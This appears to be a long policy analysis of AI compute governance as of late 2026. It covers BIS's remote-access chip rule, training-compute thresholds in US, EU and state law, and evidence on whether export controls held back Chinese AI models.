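Twelve million TPP is a small amount by the standards of 2026. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a customer would exceed the limit with 758 H100s, or with 223 B300s. The company whose engineers flew to Malaysia would have reached about three times the limit if its 300 servers held H100s, and INF Tech's Blackwell chips would have totaled about seven times the limit.

The limit concerns the chips available at one time, so what a customer can train depends on how long it keeps them. If 758 H100s run for 90 days at 40 percent of their peak speed, they perform

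758 × 989.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.40 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

That is about seven times the compute used to train GPT-3, two-thirds of that used for DeepSeek-V3, and 2 percent of the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP threshold in Biden's order. A developer could train a useful model with it, though one much smaller than the leading models of 2026. If the developer kept the chips for a year, it would get about 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, nearly three times the compute used for DeepSeek-V3, but the model might be out of date by the time it was finished.

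Egan and Heim's trigger would instead have counted total FLOP, so a customer could not have avoided it by using fewer chips for longer. BIS's limit is easier for a chip supplier to apply, because the supplier only needs to know how many chips restricted customers can use, not what they do with them. It also covers inference, which Egan and Heim left for later research. If a Chinese company rented 1,000 H100s abroad to run a chatbot, its provider would need a licence even though the company trained nothing there.

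Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer found it unclear whether operators must add together the compute they provide to separate restricted customers. If they must, a data centre can provide about 757 H100s to all its Chinese customers combined. If they need not, ten unrelated Chinese companies could each rent that many from the same data centre, for ten times the total. How this rule is read therefore affects Chinese access more than a modest change in the limit would.

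A company might also rent below the limit from several unconnected providers. That would suit inference or separate experiments, but training one large model this way is harder, because a connection fast enough for training could make the sites count as linked. BIS could still miss a company doing this if the providers did not compare records, a weakness that Egan and Heim also saw in their own scheme.

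### Whether BIS had already restricted renting in 2023

BIS says part of this control dates from its October 2023 rule, which required a licence to ship advanced chips "for an entity" with a Chinese headquarters or parent. In the 2026 rule, as quoted by Holland & Knight, BIS asserted that this requirement "is not, and has never been limited" to chips delivered to such a company. By BIS's account, it also applied if a Chinese company bought the chips indirectly, or was the exclusive or primary remote user of the data centre, where "primary" means using more than 50 percent of the compute.

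The two tests can produce different results. Suppose a data centre with 1,000 H100s rents 600 of them to a Chinese company. Those chips total 9.5 million TPP, which is below the new limit, but they make up 60 percent of the data centre's capacity. On BIS's reading, the supplier should have had a licence if it knew of the plan when it shipped the chips, even in 2024. If another data centre with 10,000 H100s rents 1,200 to the same company, the rental exceeds the new limit by more than half, but the old rule would not have applied.

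Morrison Foerster called BIS's claims about past arrangements "significant but contestable". WilmerHale noted that BIS had earlier advised that the export rules did not cover providing computing power, because the provider shipped nothing to the user. BIS's support for the Remote Access Security Act suggests that it doubted its own authority. In its January 2024 reply to BIS, CSET assumed that American and other foreign companies could still rent controlled chips to Chinese customers. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) also said that Chinese companies could rent abroad before the new rule.

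BIS's best answer is that it regulates the shipment of the chip, and that the later rental is a separate matter. If a Chinese company arranges for a Malaysian firm to buy servers that only the Chinese company will use, one can reasonably say that the supplier shipped them for the Chinese company. This argument fits INF Tech's reported arrangement in Jakarta quite well, but it is much less convincing for a cloud company that bought chips for general use and later rented 51 percent of them to a Chinese customer. The phrase that Holland & Knight quoted from the 2023 rule contains no percentage, and a supplier in 2024 could hardly have guessed that BIS would choose 50 percent.

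The rule describes the data-centre control as "a logical extension of existing controls", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This wording is compatible with either side's reading of what the old controls covered.

The dispute affects companies immediately because BIS told them to report their own violations of the 2023 requirement. A firm that does so accepts an interpretation it might have successfully challenged, but it risks a penalty if it stays silent. BIS's legal authority for the 2026 control is also uncertain, and WilmerHale doubted that existing law supports every part of it. Congress could remove that doubt by passing the Remote Access Security Act, but that would not settle what the 2023 rule meant.

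### How the 2023 ideas fared

BIS ended up with something close to the broad control that CSET had described and advised against. The table compares the main schemes.

| Scheme | Customers covered | Trigger | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET's broad option, 2023 | Anyone in China | Renting a chip above the 2022 limits | Licence for Americans who provide the service |
| CSET's narrower option, 2023 | China's military, security and intelligence services | Renting any chip | Licence for Americans who provide the service |
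| Egan and Heim, 2023 | Any developer, including American ones | Total compute around GPT-4's | Identity checks, records and reports on high-risk customers |
| Commerce Department proposal, 2024 | Foreign customers of American providers | Opening an account; training a very large model | Identity checks; reports on training |
| Remote Access Rule, 2026 | Companies based in China and other restricted countries, or owned from there | More than 12 million TPP | Ownership checks and a licence for the chips |

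CSET's forecast that renting would grow with the gap in chips was good. The documented cases from Southeast Asia date from 2025, when the gap was at its widest. Demand for AI compute was rising everywhere at the time, so the gap may not explain all of the growth. But a Chinese developer choosing between H20s at home and Blackwells in Jakarta had an obvious reason to rent. The January 2024 estimate of "likely minimal" soon stopped being true, as CSET had warned it might.

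CSET's main practical objection was that foreign providers would replace American ones. That objection is much weaker now because the 2026 rule covers both if they use advanced American chips. The ownership checks also fulfill much of the KYC duty that CSET considered essential. CSET's warning about lost customers still applies in a different form, because Chinese developers who cannot rent Nvidia chips have more reason to use Huawei's. Huawei's chip shortage limits that effect for now.

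No government measure in the record carried out Egan and Heim's general scheme. The 2024 proposal came closest, but it covered only foreign customers. BIS has since required several of the checks they suggested, but whether those checks apply depends on who owns the customer. A British or American start-up could rent enough compute for the world's largest model without triggering any of the reports they proposed.

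The rule also leaves out data centres inside the United States because, as the National Law Review explained, chips installed there have never been exported. A Chinese company that loses its access in Johor could try to rent the same chips in Virginia. Washington has more legal power over a data centre in Virginia than over one in Malaysia, and could order it to cut a customer off at once. Egan and Heim saw this as the advantage of rented compute, but the government can't use it against a customer it doesn't know about. The unfinished 2024 rule would at least have given the government the identities of foreign customers.

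Egan and Heim's claim that cloud controls can be more precise than chip controls is plausible, but the Remote Access Rule will be an imperfect test of it. BIS acts mainly through licences for the hardware and the threat of withholding future chips. It does not receive usage data from providers or order them to suspend particular customers. Case-by-case review could still be precise if BIS approved modest commercial use with conditions and refused military customers, but it could become close to a ban if BIS refused nearly everyone or did not process applications in time.

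Nobody can judge the rule's effects yet, because existing Chinese customers may keep their access until mid-February. If licences are hard to get, some will probably turn to smugglers. That would be worse for Washington than renting, because a provider can cut off a renter's access.

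## Legal duties triggered by training compute

Several of the 2023 proposals would have placed duties on any developer whose training run was large enough. They would have covered an American company that trains a very large model for its own use, on which the Remote Access Rule places no duties. Governments adopted compute-triggered duties more readily than chip registries or identity checks for cloud customers. Such duties also depend more than the other two ideas on the premise that training compute tracks capability.

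### The trigger proposed in 2023

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave the most detailed version. Its 24 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though they did not necessarily agree with everything in it. They worried that a model could have dangerous abilities nobody had predicted, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and that someone could steal it before its release. A regulator who waited to see what a finished model could do might therefore act too late.

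Before training starts, a regulator can know only the developer's plans for data, algorithms and compute. Compute is the simplest of these to turn into a rule, because developers budget for it carefully and can state it as a single number. The paper gave 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP as an example threshold and estimated that a run of that size would cost around $100 million or more. It made no firm recommendation, since no one could reliably tell in advance which models would be dangerous.

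Developers above the threshold would assess the risks of their models, let outside experts test them, and use the results to decide how to release them. The paper discussed several ways to enforce this, including voluntary certification, fines and licences. A government could require a licence before release, as it does for medicines, or before training, as the United States does for test flights of experimental aircraft. But Anderljung and colleagues thought licences might be excessive for the models of 2023, and wanted to reserve them for cases where there was evidence of large-scale risk and weaker rules seemed inadequate.

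Muehlhauser was less hesitant and included a licence to develop frontier models in his list, but he did not say how large a model would need one. He did suggest a threshold for export controls on finished models, which was the compute that $1 billion could buy in 2023. At the price of compute in *Frontier AI Regulation*, $1 billion would buy roughly 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, ten times the paper's own example.

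Anderljung and colleagues saw two problems with a fixed compute threshold. The first was that better algorithms would let developers build dangerous models with less compute. To address this, they suggested a formula that lowers the threshold over time, much as some laws adjust sums of money for inflation. The second was that another developer could take a published model below the threshold and train it further until it exceeded the threshold. They suggested light rules for publishing models within a factor of 10 or 100 of the threshold as a possible remedy.

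### How to estimate a training run

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. When it predicts the next token during training, each of its parameters (the adjustable numbers also called weights) takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations. That makes six per parameter for each token:

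training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024, uses only 37 billion of its parameters for any one token, so only those count. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (14.8 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

This is a third of the European Union's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> and a thirtieth of the American threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. The LessWrong post *How to update if pre-training is dead* gives about the same amount for R1-0528, a later DeepSeek model with the same number of active parameters.

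The formula covers only the main training run, known as pre-training, and leaves out experiments, abandoned runs and any later training. There is no standard method for measuring the total, but Heim and Koessler (2024) argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* that the details hardly matter while the largest runs grow fourfold each year. At that rate, an error of 30 percent equals little more than two months of growth, though it could still determine whether a model near the threshold triggers any legal duties.

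Regulators also depend on developers to report their training compute honestly, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) pointed out. A cloud provider could check a customer's figure against its bills, but when a developer uses its own data centre, no outside company has such records. Shavit's training logs were meant to solve this problem.

### The thresholds in law

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same number that *Frontier AI Regulation* had offered as an example three months earlier. Companies had to tell the government about training runs above that size, including planned ones, describe how they protected the weights, and share safety test results. A separate duty covered computing clusters capable of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, or about 101,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak.

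These duties lasted less than 15 months, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That month, BIS said it did not believe any existing model met the conditions of its new export control on model weights, which used the same threshold. The reporting duty therefore probably covered training plans but few, if any, finished models.

The EU AI Act has lasted longer and set its threshold ten times lower. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* described incident reporting as especially valuable because regulators may otherwise never learn of a danger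 inside a company. It also noted that the reach of this duty depends on a single definition. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since August 2026.

California needed two attempts to pass a law. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first bill, which was stricter, partly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models. A group of experts he then convened wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which advised against basing thresholds on training compute alone. It noted that models for text, images and other media need very different amounts of compute, and that compute does not indicate how many people will use a model. It also warned that a threshold based on a company's size could cover large firms in other industries that were only trying out AI.

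The state's next law, SB 53, combines the two tests. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the figure in Aipolis' *A Framework for Federal AI Policy*, and reserves its heaviest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish their safety policies and report serious incidents to the state. The law therefore doesn't cover a bank that experiments with a small model, and it spares a university that trains a very large one most of the duties.

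| Measure | Trigger | Main duties | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Report training plans, security and test results | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | More than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Notify, test, reduce risks, report incidents | In force; enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish safety policies, report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
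| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Publish safety policies, report incidents | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Training compute and a revenue test | Frontier safety duties similar in kind | Listed among "recent and pending" state laws in June 2026 |
| US control on model weights | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP or more, closed weights only | Export licence | Never enforced; removed November 2026 |

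The state laws may not last in their present form. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposed writing the substance of the California, New York and Illinois measures into federal law and then barring states from making their own rules. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft federal bill the same week. A federal law of this kind would make training-compute thresholds national again and put them in a statute, which Biden's order never did.

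### The export control on model weights

Muehlhauser's proposal for export controls on models became law, at least on paper, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Simpson Thacher & Bartlett's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025) described it as the first American export control on AI models. A company needed a licence to send the weights of a closed model abroad if the model was trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations or more. BIS would normally refuse, except for certain users in allied countries.

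Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* listed three exemptions:

- Weights that the developer had already published needed no licence.
- A closed model needed none if its developer had used less compute than went into the largest published model.
- A closed model based on published weights was exempt if the extra training stayed below 10<sup>25</sup> operations or 10 percent of the total, whichever was higher.

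The second exemption would have raised the threshold automatically. If a company published the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, no closed model trained with less compute would have needed a licence. Restricting a closed model achieves little if foreign buyers can download an equally good one. But BIS compared models only by compute, so a closed model with much better algorithms could have been exempt even if it was far more capable than any published model.

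The control also applied to weights produced abroad on American-controlled chips. Simpson Thacher & Bartlett gave the example of a Chinese company that would need BIS's permission to pass its own model to another Chinese company inside China. BIS would have found it very hard to discover such a transfer, let alone stop it.

BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, so none of this was tested. The Remote Access Rule formally removed the control in November 2026, as Holland & Knight noted. Even if fully enforced, the control would not have stopped a customer from sending a model enough questions to train a smaller model with similar abilities on the answers, without obtaining the weights. Muehlhauser had worried about this, so he also wanted some limits on remote use.

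### What better algorithms do to a fixed threshold

In November 2023, Pilz, Heim and Brown examined the problem of falling training costs in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Their first example was an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train to 93 percent accuracy in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost fell because chips had become cheaper to use and algorithms needed fewer operations.

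The two improvements affect a threshold differently. Cheaper chips leave the number of operations unchanged but let more companies afford 10<sup>26</sup> of them, so more models cross the threshold. Better algorithms allow a developer to reach the same capability with fewer operations, so some capable models stay below it. For image recognition, the operations needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months. If language models improved at that rate, the compute needed to match a 10<sup>26</sup> model would fall to 10<sup>25</sup> in

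9 × log<sub>2</sub>(10) ≈ 30 months

DeepSeek-V3 provides a rough check on the 2023 warning. It came out 21 months after GPT-4 and used about a sixth of that model's estimated 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every nine months, it would fall fivefold over that period. V3 generally scored higher than the original GPT-4, so the reduction at equal performance was larger than the raw figures show. The estimate for GPT-4 is uncertain and two models are a very small sample, but the result is close to what the warning implied. The EU threshold would have covered GPT-4 but not V3.

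Pilz and colleagues still saw a use for oversight of large training runs. Improvements that help a small developer catch up also let a large one build a better model, which they called the performance effect. Dangerous abilities would therefore probably appear first in models from the biggest spenders and reach others later. Rules for those few companies could give governments time to prepare, provided the companies shared what they found.

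Lawmakers therefore have to choose whether to lower or raise the threshold. Anderljung and colleagues suggested lowering it as algorithms improve, which is necessary to keep covering every model with a particular ability. Keeping the rules on the few companies at the frontier requires raising it instead. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, assumed that the threshold would rise. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise the EU threshold to 10<sup>26</sup>. The EU AI Act allows changes but contains no formula for them.

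The main argument for raising the threshold is that it would otherwise cover too many models. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by June 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed that level by the end of 2028, and that 81 would exceed 10<sup>26</sup>. It also forecast that the number added each year would keep growing, which could overload both regulators and smaller developers. Setting the threshold at a fraction of the largest training run to date would keep the number of covered models steadier, but models once considered dangerous would drop out of the rules because someone had trained a larger one.

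Sara Hooker, then head of research at the non-profit laboratory of the AI company Cohere, doubted the whole approach. She was a listed contributor to *Frontier AI Regulation*, but a year later she argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) that the relationship between compute and risk was "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She thought policymakers overestimated how well they could predict which abilities would emerge at which scale. Cohere's summary for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds*, recommended thresholds that adjust over time, clearer rules for counting operations, and other measures of risk alongside compute. Cohere has a commercial interest in the question because it competes with much larger developers, but events over the next two years supported much of this criticism.

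Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* added that a threshold rewards developers for finding ways to use less compute, which makes the threshold lose its effectiveness sooner. This effect is probably small, because compute is so expensive that developers already have strong reasons to save it, and the paperwork under the laws above costs little compared with a $100 million training run.

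### Reinforcement learning and inference

A more serious difficulty arose when developers changed how they use compute. After pre-training, they can improve a model through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute. They reported that later training usually added about 1 percent to the total, and at most about 14 percent in the large cases they knew of. They also argued that measuring it would be impractical, because many developers may adapt the same model many times.

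By their own figures, improvements made after pre-training could raise a model's abilities as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20 would. If a developer can add 1 percent more compute and get the benefit of a model ten times larger, total training compute is no longer a good measure of what the model can do.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that OpenAI had very likely used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Every earlier GPT model had used more compute than the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, continuing that pattern would have taken about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP of pre-training. *How to update if pre-training is dead* implies about 3 to 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for GPT-4.5, so GPT-5 could have been on either side of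 the American threshold.

GPT-5 was generally the more capable model, so ranking the two by training compute would put them in the wrong order. This is good evidence against using compute to make fine distinctions, but weaker evidence against using it to separate the frontier from everything else, because both models still needed far more compute than almost any other developer could afford. Epoch AI also thought GPT-6 would probably not repeat the reversal.

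On this point, lawmakers chose better than the academics advised. The introduction to the EU AI Act says the total should include fine-tuning and synthetic data generation, and BIS's control on model weights also counted training after pre-training. A regulator who followed the advice to count only pre-training would have missed the fastest-growing part of the work. The wider definition is harder to apply, though, because when one model generates training data for another, it is unclear how much of the first model's compute should count toward the second's total.

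Even a perfect count of training compute leaves out inference. Reasoning models can work through a problem at length before replying, and they often do better when they take longer. For one token, DeepSeek-V3 needs about two operations per active parameter, or 7.4 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP. A million tokens of reasoning on a single hard problem would take

7.4 × 10<sup>10</sup> × 10<sup>6</sup> = 7.4 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP

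That is about one part in 45 million of the compute used to train it. If a user had it reason with a thousand times more compute, the answer might be much better, but the training total would not noticeably increase.

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that extra inference compute could break the strategy of training-compute thresholds, because users could use it to raise a model from below the threshold to the abilities of one above it. A model as good as GPT-4 might not benefit from 100,000 times more inference compute, since performance often stops improving long before that. But Ord also reproduced results from the ARC Prize, a reasoning competition, in which a model kept improving as its compute rose by a factor of 10,000.

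Adding inference to the threshold would create a different problem, because the total would depend on the user as well as the model, and the same weights could go from exempt to regulated within a day. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that neither the EU AI Act nor the American order attached any duty to inference. BIS's limit of 12 million TPP on remote access does cover inference, but that rule governs who may use the chips and doesn't address whether a model is safe.

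### The defence of compute as a first filter

Defenders of thresholds accept most of these criticisms. Heim and Koessler called compute a crude proxy for capability and "an even cruder proxy" for the risk of large-scale harm. They wanted to use it only as a first filter, to decide which developers must notify the government and test their models. The test results would then determine what safety measures a model needed. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gave compute the same role.

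Supporters of compute thresholds also argued that the alternatives are worse triggers for legal duties. A regulator cannot measure a model's abilities before it exists, or count its users before its release. Developers can easily calculate compute in advance, and it roughly tracks their ability to pay for compliance. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* added that the most advanced language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. That was reasonable when the article appeared, but GPT-5 later weakened the claim.

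*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argued that the case for a compute threshold depends on what the threshold triggers. A rule that bans a model needs a careful weighing of benefits and drawbacks. A rule that only requires registration does little harm if it covers a harmless model by mistake, and the government learns who is building what. Hooker's objections are much stronger against a ban than against a registration requirement.

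The two-stage approach is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds cover too many models, but it does much less about dangerous models that fall below the threshold. Nobody has to register or test those models, so the more accurate second stage never begins. Better algorithms, later training and inference compute all make such misses more likely. *Beyond Training* cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos that lists further ways to build a frontier model under the limit, such as enlarging an existing model or reusing parts of several.

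A second trigger can cover some models that a compute threshold misses. Heim and Koessler suggested combining compute with capability tests or the number of users. The EU AI Act already lets the Commission designate a model trained with less than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP as a systemic risk if it is capable or widely used enough. If DeepSeek-V3 had worried European officials, they could have designated it this way, but they would have had to notice it after its release, when anyone could already download the weights.

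### Reporting duties without licences

Governments largely adopted the reporting half of the 2023 proposals. The EU requires notification, testing and incident reports, and the American states require published policies and incident reports. No American law appears to require a licence to train or release a large model, which Muehlhauser wanted and Anderljung and colleagues treated as a possible later step. GovAI's *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence (Response to the OSTP Request for Information)* also treated licences as a future measure. The closest American measure was the licence for exporting weights, which would have left developers free to train and sell the same model at home.

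Belfield described how a duty to notify could lead to licensing. Companies would first notify the government of a planned training run, then also submit a risk assessment, and eventually wait for approval, as they do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. Governments could enforce this by denying chips to any developer that refused to comply. Two years later, the US federal government had reversed its progress on notification. New York will require developers to register, but registration gives the state no power to refuse a training run.

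The lack of licences is not in itself a failure of the 2023 proposals. *Frontier AI Regulation* set conditions for licensing, including reliable safety tests and regulators with enough expertise to judge the results. It warned that acting too early could fix bad rules in place and strengthen the largest companies. Licensing would also make errors in the threshold much more serious. Under a reporting law, a developer just above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP has to file some documents, while one just below files nothing. Under a licensing law, the first might have to wait months for permission while the second could start at once, so the way each counted its training compute would matter a great deal.

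## Whether the controls held back Chinese AI

Training thresholds and export controls both assume that developers with more compute build more capable models. For a threshold, this only has to be roughly true of the largest developers. The controls depend on the stronger assumption that Chinese developers who get fewer chips will build weaker models, or build equally good ones later.

Writing for CNAS in October 2023, Fist and Grunewald made the testable claim that limiting smuggling to tens or hundreds of chips a year would "significantly hinder" China's ability to develop and deploy leading general-purpose models. A frontier developer needed thousands or even tens of thousands of chips, and China would need enough for several developers to keep pace with the United States. A company could manage with fewer or older chips, but it would spend more and take longer.

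Nobody has tested that claim, because smuggling never fell near that level. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers brought more than 400,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025. It is possible to test the weaker claim that leaky controls still leave China with less compute and later models. The effects on compute and on models need to be assessed separately, because a country with few chips can still train a very good model if one company gets enough of them.

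### China's share of the world's compute

Epoch AI described the 660,000 H100-equivalents it thinks smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025 as roughly 3 percent of the world's stock. That implies a world total of

660,000 ÷ 0.03 = 22 million H100-equivalents

Adding the roughly 1.2 million that China acquired through legal imports and domestic production brings its total to about 1.9 million, or 8.5 percent of the world's. If "roughly 3 percent" means anything from 2.5 to 3.5, China's share is between 7 and 10 percent, and Epoch's uncertainty about smuggling raises the upper end to about 13 percent. Even that is well below the quarter of global capacity that ITIF credited to China in 2025.

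Smuggled chips make up about a third of China's total, and H20s bought before the April 2025 ban make up another 12 percent. The rest are domestic chips and other lawful imports, such as the A800 and H800. Customs records give some support to the smuggling figure. Barik's *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips* reports that between April 2024 and June 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $600 million leaving for China. Epoch thought the difference could represent about 150,000 H100-equivalents, but cautioned that customs data alone do not prove smuggling.

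The total is a poor guide to how much China can use for training. It leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which could add a good deal. The Wall Street Journal reported on 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise*. If they are B200s, they equal about 82,000 H100s, or 4 percent of the total inside China. The total also includes domestic chips, which do little of the hardest work. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) guessed from job advertisements that Chinese companies use domestic chips fairly often for inference but rarely for pre-training large models. One exception is the developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, which says it trained an image generator entirely on domestic chips.

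Epoch estimated that the smuggled chips provided about as much compute as xAI, a single American developer, had at the time. All of China therefore had less than three times xAI's compute, divided among many companies and their customers.

The controls probably account for a good part of the shortage. Epoch noted that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and buyers would not pay that if they could get enough chips legally. This supports the more modest part of Fist and Grunewald's expectation, that enforcement would make keeping up more expensive even if it did not stop large training runs.

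### How far behind the models are

Chinese models lag American ones by much less than the difference in compute might suggest. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared leading open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, with closed ones. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported that two Chinese models in the comparison, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

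The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It combined the results into one measure of capability and compared that with the record of earlier models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) put the lag at about eight months. V4 was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had assessed, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The two government laboratories' estimates for V4 differed slightly, which is about as much agreement as one can expect when the choice of tests affects the result.

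In July 2026 the two institutes jointly tested the cyberattack skills of Kimi K3, a new model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes one test, ExploitBench, which gives a model a known vulnerability and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Its 41 tasks use flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The other test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported the scores.

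| Result | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ExploitBench score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Tasks that ended in full control of the target | 20 of 41 | 0 | 0 |
| Average steps completed in the network attack | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

Kimi K3 finished the whole network attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest American model did so six or seven times. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the public versions would do less. The simulated company also had no defenders.

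These scores and the estimate of "four to seven months" can both be accurate, though the scores seem to show a much larger gap. A gap in months measures how long ago the leaders were where the followers are now. If the leaders are improving quickly, a few months can separate a model that never gains full control of a target from one that does so half the time. The blogger thezvi made this point in *On Kimi K3* and estimated that Kimi K3 was at least four months behind and probably six. He also thought it did better on benchmarks than it would in practical work. Its preliminary score on Epoch's index of general capability fell exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models, so it was not a sudden jump.

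These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, so they do not measure China as a whole. Companies in either country may have better models they have not released. The AISI figure compares open models with closed ones, which is nearly a comparison of China with the United States only because Chinese companies currently publish the best open models. Testing a model also does not show how many people its developer can serve.

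The growth of training runs gives a rough idea of what the compute shortage alone would predict. The rest of the world has about 11 times as much compute as China. If Chinese training runs were smaller by the same factor, and the largest runs grew fourfold a year as Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, China would be behind by

12 × log<sub>4</sub>(11) ≈ 21 months

The measured gap of four to eight months corresponds to training runs only 1.6 to 2.5 times smaller. Either leading Chinese companies get a far larger share of their country's compute than this assumes, or they make up for the shortage in other ways, and both seem likely. The growth rate of training compute is also uncertain now that developers put more of their compute into later training and inference.

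### Three readings of DeepSeek's R1

The argument over how Chinese companies manage under the export controls intensified in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on its V3. R1 performed about as well as o1, the best reasoning model OpenAI had publicly released at the time, and American technology companies briefly lost hundreds of billions of dollars in market value.

Many people concluded that the controls had failed, because a fairly small Chinese company had built a model this good even though China was supposed to lack the chips for it.

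Defenders of the controls replied that DeepSeek had used chips from before the rules became strict. The company reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia could lawfully sell to China until late 2023. The number is plausible. Using the estimate of 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for V3's training, and assuming the chips ran at a third of their 16-bit peak,

3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (2,048 × 989.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.33) ≈ 4.9 million seconds

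That is 57 days. On this reading, R1 is good evidence that the first limit was badly designed, since an H800 calculates as fast as an H100, but weak evidence about the limit that replaced it.

A third group credited scarcity. The H800's slow links gave DeepSeek's engineers a reason to cut traffic between chips, and tight supplies made every saving worthwhile. Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind later made a similar point about Moonshot, which built its own software system, Mooncake, because it was short of chips. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* quoted her as saying that "a small lab with taste" can reduce the compute a frontier model needs, even if it cannot afford to serve the model to customers.

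The second and third readings fit together well, and both explain R1 better than the first does. But the third is often stretched into a claim that the controls helped China, which is much harder to believe, because an efficient company would train a still better model with more chips, as Pilz, Heim and Brown had argued in general terms in 2023. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, does not seem to have thought scarcity helped. In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, he said the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

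The same argument resumed when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Days earlier, SemiAnalysis had written that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". By early assessments, K3 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.8 but fell short of the best American models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The forecast was literally correct, though a reader might have expected a wider gap. Dylan Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, said Moonshot's talented team had made up for much of the compute shortage, and that Chinese companies could easily rent chips abroad.

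The shortage may be more visible in how Chinese companies sell their models than in how good the models are. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, thought Chinese developers publish their weights partly because they lack the chips to serve customers themselves. He has an interest in the comparison, but Somaia's remark is consistent with his view, and early users of Kimi K3 had trouble getting access. K3 also needs a lot of compute to answer. It cost an average of $0.94 per task, against $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it kept little of the price advantage that earlier Chinese models had.

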